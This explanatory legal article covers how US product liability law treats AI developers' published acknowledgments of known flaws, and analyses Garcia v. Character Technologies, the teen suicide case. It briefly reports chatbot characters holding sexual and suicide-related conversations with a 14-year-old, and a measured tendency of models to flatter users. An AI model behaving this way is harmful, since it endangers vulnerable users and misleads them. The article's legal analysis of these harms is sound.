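# Known defects in AI systems under product liability law

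## How product liability law treats a danger the maker knows about

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it in cases about soda bottles, lathes and cars. Lawyers now apply it to artificial intelligence. A company that develops a large AI model usually publishes a *system card*, which reports safety tests and known weaknesses, and it may describe further limits in blog posts and terms of use. When a developer says in one of these places that its model has a particular flaw, it makes a *published acknowledgment*. People who blame a chatbot for an injury or a death have begun to quote such statements in court.

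Product liability law has no category called "known defect", so showing that a company knew of a flaw and sold the product anyway does not by itself settle a case. A plaintiff brings particular claims and must prove different things for each. The maker's knowledge is essential to some claims, useful in others and irrelevant to at least one. An ordinary kitchen knife is not defective, even though every knife manufacturer knows that knives cut people. A manufacturer can also be liable for a flaw that nobody had noticed when the product went on sale.

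Courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Strict liability applies to a chatbot only if it is one, but negligence applies either way. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that California judges have split over social media apps, and that one court dismissed the product claims before a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026.

### Negligence and strict liability

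*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The standard statement of the rule for product design is section 398 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. They are not binding until a court adopts them, but courts often do. Under section 398, a manufacturer whose design makes a product dangerous in use is liable if it did not take reasonable care to adopt a safe design. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), where the driver of an earthmoving vehicle could not see a man standing 30 to 40 feet behind it. Simple mirrors and lights could have reduced the danger, and the court held that a jury should decide whether the maker was negligent in leaving them off.

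In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the maker knew or should have known about the danger, because nobody can guard against a risk they neither know about nor have reason to suspect.

*Strict liability* is liability for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. California's courts led its adoption in the 1960s. According to SCOCAblog, they reasoned that mass production had left buyers unable to judge what they bought or trace a careless act through a long production process, while manufacturers could anticipate hazards and insure against them. The American Law Institute included the rule in section 402A of the Restatement (Second) in 1965. Under that section, a seller of a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user" pays for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The vast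 majority of states adopted the section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law school casebook.

Section 402A left the word "defective" without much content. In 1998 the Institute published a replacement, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which sorts defects into three kinds. Section 2 defines them as follows:

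- A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its own intended design, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes.
- It has a *design defect* when a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a safer and practicable one, could have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It is defective for want of *warnings or instructions* when reasonable ones could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving them out has the same result.

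Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot gets the same trained model. A weakness that the developer has measured and reported in a system card is therefore likely to be in every copy, and a product liability dispute over it will usually be about design and warnings.

Section 2 refers twice to "foreseeable" risks, which makes the maker's knowledge relevant even though the section does not mention it. California never accepted this test for design defects, and the maker's knowledge matters less there.

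### The two tests for a defective design

In August 1970 Ray Barker was standing in for the regular driver of a high-lift loader on a building site at the University of California at Santa Cruz. The load seemed to tip on the sloping ground, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts said the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer said he had misused the loader on terrain that was too steep. The trial judge told the jury that a design is defective if it is "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the manufacturer.

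In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court reversed that verdict and set out two tests. A plaintiff needs to meet only one of them.

Under the *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, which California courts call risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury applying this second test may weigh how grave the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

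The maker's knowledge adds almost nothing under the first test, the consumer expectations test. Justice Broussard explained why in a separate opinion in the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). The test comes from warranty law, in which a seller implicitly promises that the goods will do their job safely and breaks that promise if they don't, whether or not the seller foresaw the danger. Broussard gave the example of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from ordinary use of a tampon. She relied on this test alone, and the appeal court held that the trial judge was right to refuse to instruct the jury that the maker had no duty to warn of unknown dangers.

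The consumer expectations test applies narrowly, though. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), a driver's ankles broke when the front wheel of her Camaro collapsed in a collision. The California Supreme Court kept the test for failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. In those cases, the maker may not defend itself with expert testimony about the design's risks and benefits. But ordinary drivers have no settled expectation of how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision, so the jury must weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

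The California Court of Appeal applied the consumer expectations test more narrowly in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Four days after Mallory Harcourt bought a Tesla Model X, her two-year-old climbed in through an open door while the key fob was inside, put the car in gear and drove it into her. She dropped every theory except consumer expectations. The court accepted that children foreseeably get left unattended around cars, but found that consumers share no common assumption about how a car should handle this unusual sequence, least of all a car that Harcourt herself agreed was "not a normal car". Because she had no other theory, she lost before the jury could decide. Chatbots are newer than cars, and a plaintiff who relies on this test alone takes the same risk. Some failures may still be plain enough for the test, such as a homework helper talking a child into hurting himself, which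 a juror hardly needs an expert to judge.

A published acknowledgment might even help the developer, because if everyone has heard that chatbots make things up, the ordinary user arguably expects it. In California, that argument can defeat a claim only under the first test. In *Barker*, the California Supreme Court refused to reduce a maker's responsibility because the public holds a dangerous product in low esteem. It cited its earlier decision that a jury could find a power mower with an unguarded hole defective even though anyone could see the hole.

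Courts apply the risk-utility test in most technically complex cases, and states differ on it in two ways that affect how much a maker's acknowledgment of a danger matters.

States differ on who bears the burden of proof. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court's reason was that facts about feasibility and cost are "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". The Texas Legislature has put the burden on the claimant, who must show, among other things, that a safer alternative existed. A system card that describes a working fix therefore helps a plaintiff more in Texas than in California, where the developer has to justify the design once the plaintiff has shown causation.

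States also differ on the point in time from which the jury judges a design. California juries judge it in hindsight, and they judge the product rather than the maker's conduct, so even a perfectly prudent maker can lose. Justice Mosk, also writing separately in *Anderson*, quoted a lower court's description of the law in a risk-utility case as in effect crediting the maker with present-day scientific knowledge of the risk. It therefore makes little difference whether the maker actually had that knowledge. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third), by contrast, requires the risk to have been foreseeable, and a document in which the developer describes the risk is about the strongest proof of that.

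### Warnings

In a *failure to warn* claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was defective because users did not get adequate warning of a risk. The maker's knowledge of the risk is part of this claim even under strict liability.

In *Anderson*, the California Supreme Court held that strict liability requires a manufacturer to warn only of risks that were known or knowable, given the best scientific knowledge generally available when it made and distributed the product. Carl Anderson was an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976. He worked near people installing and removing asbestos insulation, and alleged that the exposure gave him asbestosis. The manufacturers wanted to show that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. Anderson replied that this evidence concerned how careful they had been, which is irrelevant in strict liability. The court sided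 with the manufacturers, reasoning that no one can warn of an unknowable risk and that any other rule would make manufacturers insurers of their products.

The court insisted that this still differs from negligence, and gave the example of a manufacturer whose own tests show no danger when other scientists have found one. A reasonable company might trust its own tests and give no warning, so the manufacturer might not be liable in negligence, but it would still be strictly liable because the scientific community knew of the danger. Justice Mosk thought the difference often had little substance, since both claims fail unless the maker knew or could have known of the danger.

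A developer that has described a flaw in its own system card can no longer argue that the flaw was unknowable, at least for harm after the card's date. The dispute is then about whether the user got an adequate warning. The developer will want to argue that the card *was* the warning, which is hard because a warning has to reach the people at risk in terms they can act on, and few chatbot users open a long technical document. The court in *Anderson* also cautioned against the opposite strategy of warning about everything, observing that if any warning were enough to prevent liability, makers could protect themselves with warnings too broad to be useful.

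The plaintiff must also show that a proper warning would have changed the outcome. Many courts make this easier by applying the heeding presumption. Once the plaintiff shows that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate one, and the maker must produce evidence to the contrary (Jacobson, 2022).

Two limits on the duty to warn concern what users already know. First, a maker generally need not warn of an obvious or commonly known danger. FindLaw, summarising a Texas case about a loader with its rollover frame removed, gives the usual reason, which is that people can already see the risk, so a warning adds little and may do harm. Second, a maker need not warn professionals of dangers that people in their trade should already know. The California Supreme Court held this in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), where a technician alleged that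 an air-conditioning manufacturer knew that servicing its equipment could create phosgene, a poisonous gas, and had not warned him adequately. A software engineer who builds on a model and a teenager who chats with it might therefore have different warning claims over the same flaw.

The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn users later if a reasonable person in its position would. This applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the users and reasonably assume they are unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on, and when the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. A company that sold lawnmowers through hardware shops twenty years ago may not know who owns them now, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can message every user the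 same afternoon. A flaw that the chatbot company discovers and publishes after launch therefore fits these conditions unusually well.

### Whether a warning excuses a design that could have been safer

The two Restatements have opposite rules on whether a developer can leave the flaw in place if it gives a clear on-screen warning.

In comment j to section 402A, the Institute wrote that a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and that a product that is safe if they do is not defective. It reversed this position in comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), which says that warnings are no "substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a maker can reasonably design out a risk, and a warning would leave a significant part of that risk in place, the maker must design it out. People may never see a warning, may be inattentive, or may lack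 a reason to obey it. Warnings are usually enough when no reasonable safer design exists.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court chose between the two in a case whose facts strongly favored the manufacturer. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A red and yellow label on the tire, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned users never to combine these sizes. It also warned them not to lean over the tire, as Martinez was doing. He claimed that Goodrich could have prevented the explosion by using a stronger bead, the loop of steel wire that holds a tire to its rim. He did not claim that the label was inadequate.

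Goodrich had known about the problem for years. Trade association minutes from 1972 recorded broken beads on mismatched rims. A Goodrich test request from 1976 showed that a mismatched tire would explode at 73 pounds per square inch. The test's stated purpose was to develop evidence for lawsuits. Competitors had adopted the stronger bead in some tires by 1977 and 1981. Goodrich adopted it in its radial tires in 1991, a year after making the one that injured Martinez.

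A divided court rejected comment j and upheld the verdict. It treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh, along with the cost and benefit of the better bead. The dissenting justices would have held the tire reasonably safe as a matter of law, because the warning was clear and Martinez could have followed it. They also noted that tires with this label had been in few accidents. The majority agreed this was relevant and said it might have persuaded many juries.

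A notice that an AI chatbot can be wrong or can behave badly in long conversations may defeat a failure-to-warn claim. In a state that follows comment l, however, the notice does not defeat a design claim if the developer had a reasonable fix available. Courts have long applied special rules to some products that cannot be made safe with present knowledge, above all prescription drugs.

### Misuse

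Manufacturers often answer that the plaintiff used the product wrongly. In *Barker*, the California Supreme Court held that telling the jury to judge the loader by its "intended use" was an error in itself. The maker is responsible for reasonably foreseeable use, which includes *foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that it did not intend but should have expected and guarded against. Car companies do not intend their cars to crash, but the same court said in *Soule* that they have to design for collisions because collisions are foreseeable.

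Foreseeable misuse does not by itself defeat a claim, but many states reduce damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault. A plaintiff who knew of the danger and chose to take the risk has an even weaker case. To argue this, the developer has to show that the particular user knew of the danger, and posting a system card on a website is not enough.

Acknowledging a danger often makes it harder for a developer to use the misuse defence. System cards commonly report how testers got a model to break its own rules. A developer that has measured how often a kind of manipulation works will struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen anyone trying it. It is harder to decide whether the developer should have guarded against the particular use and injury, and the card may contain nothing about that.

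### How an acknowledgment enters a trial

The hearsay rule keeps most out-of-court statements from a jury when a party offers them to prove what they assert. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statement when the other side offers it, and state courts have similar rules. A system card that the company wrote and published under its own name easily qualifies. The company can still argue that the tests used deliberately hostile prompts or an earlier version of the model, or that the flaw described in the card is not the one that hurt the plaintiff.

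Publication also matters well before trial. A defendant can file a *motion to dismiss*, which asks the court to end the case because the claims fail even if the alleged facts are true. At that stage the plaintiff has not yet had *discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Martinez's lawyers had the 1976 test request because their case had reached discovery. Someone suing an AI developer can download equivalent evidence in published papers before filing.

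The law treats repairs differently from admissions. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a defendant takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff may not use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may use it for other purposes, for instance to show that the fix was feasible if the defendant denies that. The idea is that people should not hesitate to fix things for fear of looking guilty. The shield is only partial:

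- It covers measures that came after the plaintiff's injury. If a developer patched its model in March and the patch failed to protect someone in May, that person can tell the jury about it.
- It covers measures, and several federal appeals courts have held that a report or investigation after an accident is not one. A system card that describes the flaw may come in where the patch stays out.
- California's version, Evidence Code section 1151, applies when a plaintiff wants to prove negligence or culpable conduct. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims, so in a California state court the jury deciding a design defect claim can hear about the later repair. Federal courts generally follow Rule 407 even when California law governs the claim itself.

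Knowledge matters most for *punitive damages*, which a jury may add to compensation to punish conscious disregard of a known danger. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard of others' safety. If the defendant is a corporation, a senior person must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. An acknowledgment is strong evidence of awareness but much weaker evidence of disregard, since a company that measured a problem and told the public about it has at least done something. In *Martinez*, the maker had known about the danger for two decades, and competitors' tires had a safer design. The jury awarded $5.5 million in compensation and $11.5 million in punitive damages. The evidence was enough for liability, but the court of appeals struck out the punitive award because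 it found no evidence of gross negligence.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer reports in its system card that its chatbot's *safeguards* (the training, filters and rules meant to stop harmful output) fail in 3 of every 100 long conversations, and that a fix would cut this to 1 in 100. Users have 10,000 long conversations a year. One in every 100 failures leads to serious harm, resulting in a loss of $5 million each time. The fix would cost $4 million a year, and the developer releases the model without it.

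| | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 300 | 100 |
| Serious harms a year | 3 | 1 |
| Expected loss a year | $15 million | $5 million |

The fix avoids $10 million of harm and costs $4 million:

10,000 × (0.03 − 0.01) × 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $10,000,000

On these numbers, the design fails the risk-utility test by $6 million a year. *Barker* also lets a jury count the harmful side effects of a safer design. If the fix made the chatbot refuse harmless requests, the developer could put a value on the lost help, which would have to exceed $6 million a year for the design to pass. The developer could also dispute the harm rate. If only one failure in 250 led to serious harm, the benefit of the fix would fall to $4 million, equal to its cost.

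The plaintiff got only two of these numbers, the failure rates, from the system card, which also disclosed that a fix exists. The card doesn't include how often a failure hurts someone, how large the loss is, or what the fix costs. In Texas, the plaintiff has to find evidence of these. In California, the developer has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The plaintiff must also link the flaw to the injury. In *Soule* the court accepted that a defect is not a legal cause of harm that would have happened anyway. Here the fix would have prevented two of every three serious harms, so without other evidence, it more likely than not would have prevented this one. If the fix had only cut the failure rate from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100, it would have prevented one in three, and the statistics would favour the developer. Courts are wary of percentages alone, so a real plaintiff would want to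 show from the chat logs how the safeguards failed and what the fix would have changed.

If the developer ran the same tests but kept the results to itself, the design would be just as defective, because the fix would still avoid $10 million and cost $4 million. The defect would be harder to prove, though, because the plaintiff would have to get the failure rates through discovery, if the case got that far. If the developer never ran the tests, the risk-utility claim in California would again be the same, since the jury judges the product in hindsight. The warning claim would depend on whether the science of the time could have revealed the flaw, and the negligence claim on whether a reasonable developer would have tested for it. Only the punitive claim would generally fail, unless the plaintiff could show that the developer suspected the danger and chose not to investigate.

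An admitted flaw does not always make a design defective. If the card stayed the same but the fix cost $12 million, the developer would have admitted the same flaw and the same failure rate, but the only known remedy would cost more than the harm it prevents. The design would then probably not be defective under the risk-utility test, though the developer might still owe users a warning.

| Claim or issue | Part that the maker's knowledge plays | What the system card in the example helps to prove | What remains to prove or dispute |
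|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Essential: the maker knew or should have known of the risk | Knowledge of the failures and of a fix | That shipping without the fix was unreasonable; causation |
| Design defect, consumer expectations test | None | Little; the developer may cite it to argue that users expected the flaw | That ordinary users have a settled expectation and the product fell below it |
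| Design defect, risk-utility test in California | None in principle; the jury judges in hindsight | The failure rates and the feasibility of a fix | Causation, for the plaintiff; that benefits outweigh risks, for the developer |
| Design defect, Restatement (Third) | Indirect: the risk must be foreseeable | Foreseeability and an alternative design | That the alternative was reasonable and its omission left the product not reasonably safe; causation |
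| Failure to warn, strict liability | Essential: the risk was known or knowable | That the risk was known | That users got no adequate warning and would have heeded one |
| Failure to warn after sale | Essential: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk | Knowledge from the date of the card | That the developer could reach users and a reasonable seller would have warned them |
| Misuse as a defence | Indirect: the maker answers for misuse it should have expected | That the developer foresaw the kind of use it tested | Whether this use was of that kind; the user's share of fault |
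| Punitive damages | Essential: awareness of the danger | Awareness | Conscious disregard, usually by clear and convincing evidence |

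## Garcia v. Character Technologies: research findings as proof of knowledge

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people hold long conversations with chatbots that play characters, and he talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone in his room, quit basketball and did worse at school. He died by suicide in February 2024, when he was 14.

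His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The defendants were Character Technologies, which made the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where the two founders had developed chatbots until they left in November 2021. In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) alleged a defective design, missing warnings, negligence and several other wrongs. Much of her evidence that the defendants knew of the danger was what Google's researchers had written and its managers had decided before Character.AI existed.

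The defendants moved to dismiss an amended version of the complaint. In her *Order* (2025), filed on May 21, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of the claims go forward. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct. Because Conway had to take the alleged facts as true, she decided only what they could support if Garcia proved them and made no finding about what anyone actually knew.

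### Product or service

Strict liability requires a product, and the defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, which is also OpenAI's position on ChatGPT. Florida's supreme court adopted section 402A of the Restatement (Second) in 1976. That section gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. The Restatement (Third) defines products as tangible goods, and includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible goods.

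In older cases about entertainment, courts had refused to apply product liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books, or to a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court distinguished a physical container from the content it carries. On that view, the film on a video cassette is not a product, although the cassette itself would be a defective product if it caught fire.

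Social media apps are harder to divide up this way, and judges have disagreed about them. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook closer to a service than a product. The same year, a federal court in California asked whether each platform feature resembled tangible property or content, and let many of the claims proceed. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) traces the trend back to *Lemmon v. Snap*, where two boys died in a high-speed crash while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents could sue over the filter's design because Snap had made it.

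Conway relied most on a Florida trial court's decision in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the driver's app was distracting. The Florida court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and had nothing to do with the ideas it conveyed. Conway reached the same kind of split result. Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". She sorted Garcia's complaints about it as follows:

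| Design choices | Content |
|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Some characters had sexual conversations with Sewell |
| It had no reporting mechanism | Characters made remarks about suicide |
| Its characters had programmed human mannerisms, such as stuttering | |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | |

Conway reasoned that the content of the conversations may have finally hurt Sewell, but that the conversations were possible only because of the design choices. Under that reasoning, a plaintiff can bring in a lot of content through the design claim.

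Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thinks the distinction makes no sense. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), he argues that nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it shows people, and that designing an app is itself a form of expression. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring such checks. The US Supreme Court considerably weakened this last argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify age.

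The first objection is a good one, because Conway counted the characters' human mannerisms as design even though a mannerism such as typing "Uhm" is made of words. This matters for published acknowledgments, since the flaws that developers report are usually tendencies in what a model writes, such as flattering users or inventing facts. If stuttering across many characters is a design choice, a measured tendency to flatter plausibly is one too, while a single flattering sentence looks more like content. Conway didn't state this distinction, and another judge could treat both as content.

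### Awareness of the risk and the duty of care

To sue in negligence, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not normally require anyone to prevent another person's suicide. It makes an exception for those who take custody of a person, such as hospitals, but Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son.

Conway found a duty in a broader rule from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992). Under that rule, anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must take precautions if they can control the risk. She wrote that the amended complaint was "replete with allegations that Defendants were aware of the inherent risks". By releasing the app to the public anyway, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control.

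Under *McCain*, a company's duty depends on whether the risk was foreseeable, not on whether the company knew of it. A company that had never studied its chatbot could therefore owe the same duty if a sensible person would have foreseen the danger. A record of the company's own concerns saves the plaintiff from having to argue that the risk was foreseeable, but it proves only that the company owed a duty. Garcia would still have had to show that the defendants took too little care and that this caused her son's death.

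### Research as evidence of actual knowledge

Garcia needed stronger evidence for her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. A plaintiff making that claim must show that someone else committed a wrong, that the defendant had *actual knowledge* of it, and that the defendant gave substantial help. Proof that the defendant should have known, or was reckless in not finding out, is not enough.

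Most of the precedents Conway used concern banks whose customers were running frauds. Courts don't treat a bank's failure to notice red flags, such as odd activity in an account, as knowledge. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2014), by contrast, the plaintiff alleged that the bank's fraud investigator had looked into the accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on. The appeals court held that this could support an inference of actual knowledge.

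Google's research staff were Garcia's equivalent of the bank investigator. In 2021 Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to release LaMDA, a chatbot model they had developed at Google, but the company refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. According to Garcia, Google employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text". She explained the worry by quoting *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper by the linguist Emily Bender and co-authors who included Google researchers. They argued that a language model strings words together from statistical patterns without any understanding, while people instinctively read the result as a message from someone who means it and can answer for it.

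In Conway's summary, Garcia alleged that internal reports revealed LaMDA's defects and that several employees had researched the dangers to users. Conway held that these allegations went beyond red flags and, if true, could support a plausible inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

The judge did not mention the published paper in that passage, but the paragraphs of the complaint she cited for the employees' research include the ones that quote it. It is unclear from the order whether the paper would have been enough without the internal reports, and there are reasons to doubt it.

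An academic paper is evidence of what its authors believed, which may not be what their employer believed. According to Garcia's original complaint, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google alleged that the company fired her in connection with a paper on these risks. That suggests management had read the paper, but also that it disagreed with it. Google's refusal to release LaMDA is better evidence of what the company believed, because the company made that decision.

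The research also concerned LaMDA and language models in general, whereas Sewell used a later product from another company. Goldman points out that Google or Character Technologies may have fixed the problem after 2021, or believed they had. Conway could not consider evidence of either on a motion to dismiss. At summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence both sides have gathered, that evidence might have defeated the claim.

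The danger described in the paper is very general, and many people read too much into a chatbot's words without coming to harm. Conway connected it to this case in the part of her order on Google's liability as a component supplier. She identified the defect as the model's human-like character and said the result was that Sewell had ascribed too much meaning to the text, the same words Garcia had used for the employees' concern. A plaintiff whose injury happened just as a researcher predicted has a much better argument than one who can only cite a long list of possible harms.

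Google objected that aiding and abetting makes no sense here, since strict liability does not depend on knowledge. Conway answered that the manufacturer may be liable for a defect it knew nothing about, but the helper is liable only if it knew of the defect.

On the component claim, she reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. That should reassure people who publish AI research. The claim survived because Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and gave the startup computing hardware without which there would have been no product. Goldman still worries that the ruling could expose any company that supplies a model for someone else's chatbot to liability.

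Garcia assembled this case without access to Google's files. Her original account of Google's concerns cites newspaper reports and recorded interviews in its footnotes. Evidence about her son was harder to get. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed his last messages but that she had not been allowed to see them, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

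### Warnings, and a risk disclosed only in a technical paper

The relevant knowledge for the failure-to-warn claim was the plaintiff's. Conway noted that under Florida law, the claim fails on causation if the plaintiff already knew of the risk, or if she did not read the product's warning label, since she would not have read a better one either.

The defendants also argued that Garcia's claim failed because she had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read software warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. It was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

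If a developer discloses a limitation only in a technical paper, a parent who has never heard of the paper does not know of the risk, so the first rule leaves her claim intact. That rule depends on what she knew, not on what she could have looked up. She would probably lose if she had read a newspaper article about the paper and still let her child keep using the system. An AI researcher who had cited the paper in her own work would probably lose too.

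The developer might instead argue that the paper was a warning the parent failed to read. But Conway stated that rule about a warning label that comes with the product, and a conference paper doesn't come with an app. The parent's complaint is that the developer put the information where she would never see it. If her failure to read the paper defeated the claim, developers could meet their duty to warn the public by publishing in academic journals. The paper can therefore prove that the developer knew of a risk without proving that its users did.

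In her original complaint, Garcia alleged that the app's dangerous qualities were "unknown to everyone but Defendants". That is hard to reconcile with a published paper that anyone could read. It would be safer and more accurate to allege that specialists knew about these qualities but parents did not.

Garcia would also have to prove at trial what she only had to allege in the complaint. The defendants could ask her under oath which warnings she had read and what she did about them. Children's accounts raise a further difficulty, according to Goldman, because a warning inside the app would have appeared on Sewell's screen and his mother might never have seen it. A parent is more likely to see an app's age rating, and Character.AI was rated 12 and over until August 2024.

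### The First Amendment defence

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the suit. If they were right, none of this evidence would have mattered. They said that a chatbot's output is speech and that users have a right to receive it, not that the chatbot itself has rights.

Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold", so early in the case, that the output of Character.AI's language model is speech. Video games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and in her view the defendants had not explained how a chatbot's output does so. She also drew on Justice Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett had asked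 whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a social media company uses an AI tool to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them.

This left the issue open. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued in a brief supporting Garcia that a court needs a factual record before it can decide the issue. After the ruling, the Tech Justice Law Project, one of Garcia's legal teams, announced in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the outputs are not protected speech and that the language model is a product. Conway held neither, and her product ruling covered only the app, not the language model, and applied only in part.

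Goldman called the suggestion that strings of words might not be speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, also rejects the doubt on which the ruling rests. In a podcast about the case two weeks before the order (Volokh and Bambauer, 2025), he imagined a robot that scans library books and puts them online. A reader finds *Romeo and Juliet*, identifies with it and dies by suicide. No speaker's rights are at stake, because Shakespeare is dead and the robot's owner may not know the play was on the shelf. Volokh thinks the First Amendment would still bar a lawsuit, because liability would deprive every other reader of the play, and that the same reasoning protects what a chatbot writes.

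He also cautioned against treating foreseeability as decisive. A newspaper that reports on someone accused of a terrible crime can foresee that a reader might attack the accused, but that alone does not make it liable. A court must also find that publishing was unreasonable and consider how much liability would deter valuable speech.

Volokh accepted that a private conversation might differ from a book, and that a court could perhaps hold a speaker liable for ignoring clear signs that a particular listener was in danger. He doubted that this could work for chatbots, because the software can't distinguish someone who is suicidal from someone playing a part, though he allowed that the rules might differ for children. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, agreed that the First Amendment applies but thought some plaintiffs should win anyway. She noted that a company with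 long records of each user's conversations knows far more about its audience than a songwriter does.

If Volokh is right, research like *Stochastic Parrots* is weak evidence, because it describes how people in general respond to machine-written text. A plaintiff would need proof of what the company knew about the particular user, which is more likely to come from chat logs than a published paper.

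No defendant had raised Section 230, so the order did not decide whether it applies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) noted that nobody had invoked it in the chatbot cases as of that October.

### No appeal, a settlement and a bankruptcy

In federal court, a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait until the case is over to appeal. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a debatable legal issue if resolving it might speed up the case. Character Technologies asked for one, with support from FIRE, a free speech group that describes the dispute in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Judge Conway refused in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go on even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals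 court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations to review the ruling.

No higher court has reviewed the order. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a decision by one federal trial judge does not bind them, and Florida's courts have the final say on Florida product liability law. Conway could also have reconsidered her ruling later in the case. Johnson says that most such rulings have only allowed plaintiffs to pursue their claims. Even so, those plaintiffs can then demand internal documents and negotiate a settlement from a much stronger position. *Garcia* is good authority that a complaint built on a company's research can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that such research proves knowledge at trial.

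The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before Conway had decided that question. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), they had 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It told the bankruptcy court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its lack of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were one of several causes, and the company also stressed how expensive its product was to develop. It owed more than $50 million and had a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's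 *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

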